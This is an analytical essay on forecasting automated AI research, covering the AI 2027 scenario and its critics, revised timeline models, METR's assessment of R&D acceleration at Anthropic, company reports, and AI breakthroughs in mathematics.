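Real steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is easier than people think, which gives each step a 95 per cent chance, and an even chance that it is harder, which gives each 65 per cent. The average is still 80 per cent, but the chance of completing all four rises from 41 to about 50 per cent. Real routes also share obstacles. If there is an even chance that a worldwide ban or a long chip shortage blocks all three, and each otherwise has a 60 per cent chance, then each still has 30 per cent overall, but the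 chance that at least one succeeds falls from 66 to 47 per cent. Shared causes therefore raise Ana's chances when she needs every step to succeed and lower them when she needs only one route.

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, and multiplied these to get roughly 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has already survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start. Yudkowsky calls the failure to make this adjustment the multiple-stage fallacy. To avoid it, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each stage would be if all the earlier ones had succeeded.

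A route that will probably take a century adds little to a forecast about the next twenty years, though Ana is similarly tempted to count it. If training has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding in that time, and emulation and simulated evolution have 1 per cent each, the two extra routes raise her total only to about 31 per cent. Most dated forecasts therefore depend almost entirely on whether one method works.

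### Straight lines on a graph

Some forecasters name the steps they expect, which lets other people check the early ones before the last one is due. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6 per cent chance. It credits the company for making a prediction but says it should also have made intermediate ones.

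Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named several in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He first noted that companies were increasing the computing power they used for training about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were providing a similar gain. Together, these trends increase what he called effective compute about tenfold a year. His best guess was that it would grow about 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027.

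This link rests on data. Epoch AI found that better methods halved the necessary computation every eight months, which is a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year and close to Aschenbrenner's figure. But the expectation that the trends would continue was a judgement about money, electricity and the supply of new ideas.

Aschenbrenner also argued that developers would remove limitations that stopped models from using their abilities, for example by giving them tools, a longer memory and time to think. He called this "unhobbling" and expected it to turn chatbots into agents that could work alone on long projects. He had to rely on judgement because nobody had a unit for measuring unhobbling, and his judgement has proved good.

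The weakest link is the one from effective compute to intelligence. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student. He thought another jump of the same size could produce a machine able to do the work of an AI researcher, and wrote that believing this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". But the straight lines are for computing power and efficiency, and he added the comparison to school years himself. A jump from preschool to high-school level doesn't guarantee that another jump of the same size will reach the level of an AI researcher.

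In the last step of Aschenbrenner's forecast, companies run the equivalent of a hundred million AI researchers, who do ten years' work on algorithms in a year or less. He bases this on a rough model and on his judgement that shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would slow progress but not stop it.

### The stages of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, divides the route more finely. Its authors included the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month, with long supplements that explain the forecasts. The table lists the stages and the support for each.

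| Stage | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding for AI research, far faster and more cheaply than people | March 2027 | Data on the length of tasks AI can do, a model that extends them, and judged inputs |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best person and faster | August 2027 | Judgement of the work remaining, and a model of the speed-up |
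| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best person | November 2027 | The same, with no comparable system to learn from |
| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, far better than the best person | December 2027 | The same |

The superhuman AI researcher comes closest to the first machine. The forecasters estimated that, without help from AI, people would need roughly four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, 19 more to reach the superintelligent researcher and 95 for the rest. In the story, these 118 years of work take nine months, because the forecasters assumed that AI speeds up research about fivefold at the first stage, 25-fold at the second, 250-fold at the third and 2,000-fold at the last. At 250 times human speed, 95 years of work takes about four and a half months, and at 2,000 times it takes two and a half weeks.

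The division is correct, but nobody has observed a superintelligent researcher or measured how much work separates one from a superhuman researcher. The model's dates therefore still depend on guesses about both.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he and his colleagues chose what they thought most likely for the main points and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals. This is a sensible way to write a scenario, but readers can easily take a vivid story for a more probable one, even though every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

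### What the data could support

The forecast for the superhuman coder has the most data behind it, so it is the best place to test whether a named step is also well supported. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, went through the forecast's code and explanation in detail and found the structure of the model "highly questionable".

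The forecast used measurements by METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. METR times people on a range of tasks, then finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time. This length, called the AI's 80 per cent time horizon, was about 15 minutes when the forecasters began. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

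They gave about 40 per cent of the probability to a curve on which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. On that curve it would reach six weeks of working time after about 45 months and ten years of working time after 73. They gave another 40 per cent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on, and although there are infinitely many of them, they add up to only

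4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

After 29 months on this curve, the horizon is six weeks; after 37 months, it is ten years; and after 45 months, it is infinite. These figures leave out AI's effect on the speed of research, which the forecasters added separately and which brings the dates forward. Because the curve reaches every horizon within 45 months, the starting point hardly matters. titotal reports that when a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely time for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

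The forecasters preferred a second model, which started from RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research. They described fitting a curve to AI scores on these tasks to find when AI would match the best people. titotal found that the code instead used dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen themselves, though Lifland said the curve had informed their choice. The model then added time for several gaps between success on such tasks and real superhuman coding, such as working on much larger programs. These times were direct guesses, and by titotal's count they totaled about two years, compared with a year and a half for the part based on time horizons.

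titotal's best evidence is a pair of curves. Each has three adjustable numbers, and they fit METR's eleven data points about equally well. On one, the time horizon is infinite by 2030. On the other, it is a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and the dates they gave for a superhuman coder ran from mid-2026 to never. Ben had said that nobody knows the route. titotal shows that even where forecasters have measured part of it, the measurements can't tell them what comes next.

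Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent their model, and they dropped one argument for the accelerating curve. But they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They replied that a forecaster has to estimate some important factors for which there is no data yet. This is fair, since leaving a factor out is also a guess about its size. They expected acceleration mainly because they thought long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do. Someone who can carry out a hundred-year project probably needs few new skills for a thousand-year one, whereas going from one day to ten may require learning to plan.

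*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objected that titotal demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of titotal's criticism, and its author had already set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code. Davies, in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, complained more broadly that the reports cited in *AI 2027* don't contain evidence for its predictions.

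titotal is right about what the data can support. That doesn't make the forecast worthless, because Kokotajlo and Lifland know the field well and their opinions are worth something. But a reader should give the date as much weight as she would give their opinion, and no more because it came out of a simulation.

### The latest revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. At the end of 2025 it introduced a new model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides into automating coding, automating research taste (the ability to judge which experiments are worth running) and the intelligence explosion. In this model, the project replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

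Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Newspapers reported that the group had pushed its forecast back. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters replied that these reports contained substantial errors, including comparing an old most likely year with new medians. The two can be far apart, because a forecaster may think 2027 is the most likely single year and still think a later date is more likely than not. None of the forecasters had a median of 2027 when *AI 2027* came out.

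Three months later they moved the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. One reason was that METR's newer measurements showed time horizons growing faster. Another was a judgement by Kokotajlo, who lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

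METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It notes that changing one of the 33, which governs whether doublings get easier, could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to forecast a date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings,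 or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

The present speed-up is uncertain. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as a rough lower limit, from a METR study that he and METR both thought had underestimated the effect. The same calculation gives the spring of 2030 with that figure, and the autumn of 2027 with a fourfold speed-up, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the methods were independent, because he chose the main inputs for all of them. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland did look at some, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

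They also compared events with *AI 2027* itself and found that progress was going at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Naming the steps makes this kind of check possible, whereas a vague forecast can't be shown to be running late. But the revised date holds only if the remaining steps are as the scenario describes them.

The two main forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, have not converged on a date. In one exchange, AI Futures Project attributed their biggest disagreement outside the model to "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo finds it intuitive that today's coding agents will soon lead to an Automated Coder, while Lifland expects it to take longer. When a reader pointed out in August that their dates were as far apart as before, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

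The August update also made the dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasters had been inconsistent about this before. A month earlier, the same group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported. Nordmann could hardly object to their dated claim becoming conditional again, since this time they state the condition openly. Anyone who wants to know when an Automated Coder will actually arrive must also estimate what governments will do.

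Another reader asked how a speed-up could show that a company would be willing to lay off all its programmers. If AI multiplies what each programmer does by twenty, a company with no programmers still gets nothing. The full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that eventually reaches 100%. The forecasters explain that otherwise people would always be better at some important tasks, which they consider unrealistic. They may well be right, but the model can then help Ana estimate when AI will do all the coding only if she already believes that some day it will.

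## What AI now contributes to building its successors

AI companies use AI in their own research every day, so Ben can look at what it does there instead of arguing about what it might do. If Christiano is right that a mediocre contributor comes before a great one, the mediocre stage should show up in the companies' records. The hard part is knowing what to look for, because AI can do a great deal of a laboratory's work without bringing the next discovery any closer. Four kinds of contribution need different evidence:

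1. AI writes code. A company can count the lines, though it should also ask how many of them anyone would have bothered to write by hand.
2. AI runs experiments. It sets up a test, fixes whatever breaks and reports the result. The evidence would be records of experiments that AI carried through from start to finish, with people checking a sample of the reports.
3. AI chooses research directions. The best evidence would be a contest in which AI and human researchers get the same computing power, pick what to work on, and wait to see whose choices lead to better models.
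4. AI produces a better successor with little human help. A company would have to leave nearly all the decisions to AI, from the first plan to the finished model, and compare the result with what its own staff could have made.

An AI would be the first machine only if it built a better successor than its makers could. Most published figures on AI's contribution cover writing code, because that is the easiest part to measure. Toner, Beers and colleagues write in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers take such figures as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming, while others see only an ordinary extension of the software that researchers already used.

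A calculation shows why both readings are possible. Suppose coding takes up 40 per cent of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 64 per cent as long as before, so research goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, research would go only 1.7 times faster. To gain more than that, the company needs AI to help with the other 60 per cent.

### What the companies report

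*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning no significant speed-up of the research process as a whole. Decrypt explained the reasons in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

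The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives the same safety report's figures on coding. AI wrote over 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with about 75 per cent AI involvement rose from 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, though people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of changes. AI took over most of the coding within five months, but Google saw no significant change in the speed of its research. This is good evidence that a company can automate a lot of coding without making much faster progress, at least at first.

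Less than seven weeks after Google released Argon, Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind, seemed to say the opposite when he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps the company's researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

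Kavukcuoglu had also revealed that AI agents control part of DeepMind's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini. This goes beyond coding, because deciding which experiments to run is at least a small part of choosing research directions. But Faisal (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that Google hasn't said how much of the budget the agents control or which experiments they are allowed to choose. An agent that picks the next ten settings to try has much less responsibility than one that decides to abandon the transformer. Kavukcuoglu said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

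Google's two statements may both be true. Kavukcuoglu spoke later, about more models, and partly about how often Google releases them. He also used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps people improve AI, and such help needn't make each improvement easier than the last. AI can also be a major factor in progress that isn't getting faster. Suppose the easy discoveries are running out, so that the same researchers would achieve 20 per cent less this year than last. If AI raises their output by 25 per cent, progress continues at the old rate, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. To tell whether this is happening, one would need to know how fast Gemini would have improved without AI's help.

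In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI tries to measure how much coding agents speed up its own research. Its measures include how much researchers use the agents, what the agents cost compared with human labour, how many lines of code change, how many experiments the company runs, and how capable its models are. OpenAI describes the agents' performance as uneven.

Of these measures, the most useful to Ana is how fast the models improve, because a company can't raise it just by being busier. Heavy spending on agents shows that researchers find them worth the money. The number of experiments is closer to what she wants to know, but it could rise simply because experiments have become easier to set up.

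OpenAI measures this with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The index gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark is roughly

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets half marks. Researchers find the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together, which lets them compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if the two took mostly different tests.

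### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study so far of whether AI is accelerating research at a leading company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted it. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

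METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or that other companies might do more than Anthropic to tune their models for benchmarks.

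Anthropic's faster pace could have come from buying more chips or hiring more researchers rather than from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

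These figures give a rough estimate of how much AI speeds up progress. If Anthropic is going at twice its old pace and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, the company would be going at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80 per cent share, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Either effect would be large, but far smaller than the 25-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* assigned to its superhuman AI researcher.

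Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. METR's judgement still deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself, because METR saw the evidence and had less reason to exaggerate.

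METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also thinks the study shows events running several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the scenario's forecasters had judged that events were running somewhat behind it.

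But an intelligence explosion requires something like a pace that keeps rising, with each improvement making the next one come sooner, not just a faster pace. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years of progress every year. If it keeps that pace, it will have made six years of progress in three years. If its pace instead doubles every year, from two to four to eight, it will have made fourteen. The two cases look the same in the first year, and METR had only about a year of data after the change.

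METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses what Anthropic said about its own models in an August risk report. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Google's steady trend doesn't refute METR's finding, because the two companies use different indexes and may be at different stages.

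### What outside tests have found

People who use AI are poor judges of how much it helps them. In early 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited sixteen experienced developers of large open-source programs. The developers listed 246 jobs they needed to do, such as fixing a bug, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, jobs took them 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

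Those were early tools, and the developers knew their own programs so well that AI could add little to their knowledge. METR began a second experiment in August 2025. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out the possibility that AI had no effect. A 4 per cent reduction in time corresponds to the 1.04-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo used as his lower limit.

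In February 2026, METR decided it had to change the design of its experiment because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back jobs they didn't want to risk having to do without it. The experiment was therefore missing many of the jobs on which AI would have helped most.

Anthropic's staff have better tools than the developers in the first trial had, and their estimate of an average fourfold speed-up may be right. But those developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower, so a survey can't establish how much AI helps.

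METR measures AI's time horizon, the length of software task on which it succeeds half the time, without relying on anyone's impressions. In 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It reached almost an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and has grown faster with newer models.

METR has nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Its first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to test. Timing three experts on each of twenty month-long tasks would take five years of skilled labour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

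A test that has become too easy can make progress look slower than it is. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that AI research was producing less and less for the money. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the maximum MMLU score is 100, and the best models were already around 90 by 2025, so they could not have gained another 16 points however fast they were improving.

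A time horizon is also a poor guide to how well a model does work that a computer can't mark. METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and an automatic score, whereas a researcher often has to work out what the task is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, which is largely research about AI, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

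GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace depends heavily on a version of that index. If the index doesn't reflect a 17-point gap between two models, it may also be a poor measure of how much better this year's models are at research than last year's. The error could go in either direction, though here the index understated Anthropic's model relative to its rival.

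The models' mistakes on research tasks are more informative than their scores. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. An AI with these faults can be very useful to a researcher who directs it and reads its output. It would be much less useful for choosing research directions, because it would tend to choose familiar ones and overrate the results. Epoch AI is a small organisation that mostly studies AI and doesn't build it, so the same models might do better on the narrower problems of a company's training team.

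### Whether AI can supply breakthroughs

More labour may not be enough if a smarter AI requires a breakthrough, as Chiang argued. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that people had come up with every major advance in AI architecture of the previous three years. He added that no leading model had proposed and tested a new kind of architecture that its makers hadn't supplied.

Within a year AI was making breakthroughs in mathematics. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

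The same month, OpenAI released an AI's solution to a famous problem in linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits. A furniture maker might use linear programming to decide how many tables and chairs to make from the wood and labour available. Researchers already had efficient methods, but the number of steps they took could grow with the number of digits in the data. Researchers had spent decades looking for an efficient method without this defect, and the AI found one. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts called this one of the two big open problems in optimisation, and OpenAI's AI also solved the other.

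These results show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. The linear programming result is an especially good example for Ana because it is a new algorithm, and AI researchers also look for new algorithms. But mathematicians had already defined exactly what would count as a solution to each problem, and nobody has stated a problem whose solution would be the first machine.

Mathematics also has an unusually good way to get rid of mistakes, because Lean can reliably reject faulty proofs written in its language. An unreleased OpenAI model tried about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) puts the number it solved or made progress on at 372, or about 9 per cent. A mathematician who failed on nine problems out of ten would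 still be extraordinary if someone else reliably discarded the failures. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error, the sort of mistake a computer check would catch.

In AI research, the equivalent of checking a proof is usually training a model, which can take weeks and give the wrong answer. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a lucky run can make a useless idea look good. Suppose one idea in a hundred is a real improvement, and that every real improvement passes its experiment, but so do 5 per cent of the other ideas. If an AI produced a million ideas, the company would have to pay for a million experiments to test them all. About 60,000 ideas would pass, but only 10,000 of those would be real improvements.

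The linear programming proof guarantees that the number of steps will never grow too fast, but a furniture maker can't use it to predict whether the algorithm will run quickly on her problem. The simplex method, the most popular older algorithm, can be hopelessly slow on problems that mathematicians designed to defeat it, yet companies have used it successfully since the 1940s. AI researchers mostly care about how a method performs in practice, and they have no theorem that predicts whether a new architecture will be better at chemistry.

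Parts of AI research are almost as easy to check as a proof. If new training software gives the same answers in less time, it is better, and AlphaEvolve has already found improvements of that kind. Other problems, such as training an equally good model with half the computing power, have a clear score, though each test costs money. Scaling laws also let researchers learn a good deal from small, cheap models. A company could let AI work on thousands of such problems without first working out how to judge a research direction, which is harder.

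The results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence that AI can find new methods when someone gives it a clear target and a reliable test, but weaker evidence that it can choose the target. Epoch AI's models stuck with their first attempts and overrated their own work. In mathematics, a proof checker would have exposed both problems.

### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading AI researchers on his podcast, shortened his forecast for superintelligence largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

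Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went very quickly from helping mathematicians to solving problems that had defeated them. METR's study gives his view some support, since Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up before AI could match the company's best researchers. If he is right, AI could soon be making many of the discoveries that lead to the first superintelligence, while people still run the project.

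Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower progress, is less impressed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), which Patel published two weeks later, he gave about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil had given some of his reasons the year before in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), where he and the economist Matthew Barnett argued that researchers do much more than abstract reasoning. Researchers also run long projects, work with other people and handle many kinds of practical problems, and an AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too. Erdil and Barnett added that research needs experiments and equipment, which extra thinking can't fully replace. On this view, mathematics is a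 poor guide to AI research because it is the kind of work that AI was likely to master early.

Erdil still sees a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Patel expects it to match the best of them by 2030. They disagree mostly about what will happen once AI can do the reasoning. Patel's view implies that the companies' capability indexes should soon rise faster and faster, including the one that Google found rising steadily. If Erdil is right, the companies could keep automating research tasks for years and still have to wait for their experiments to finish.
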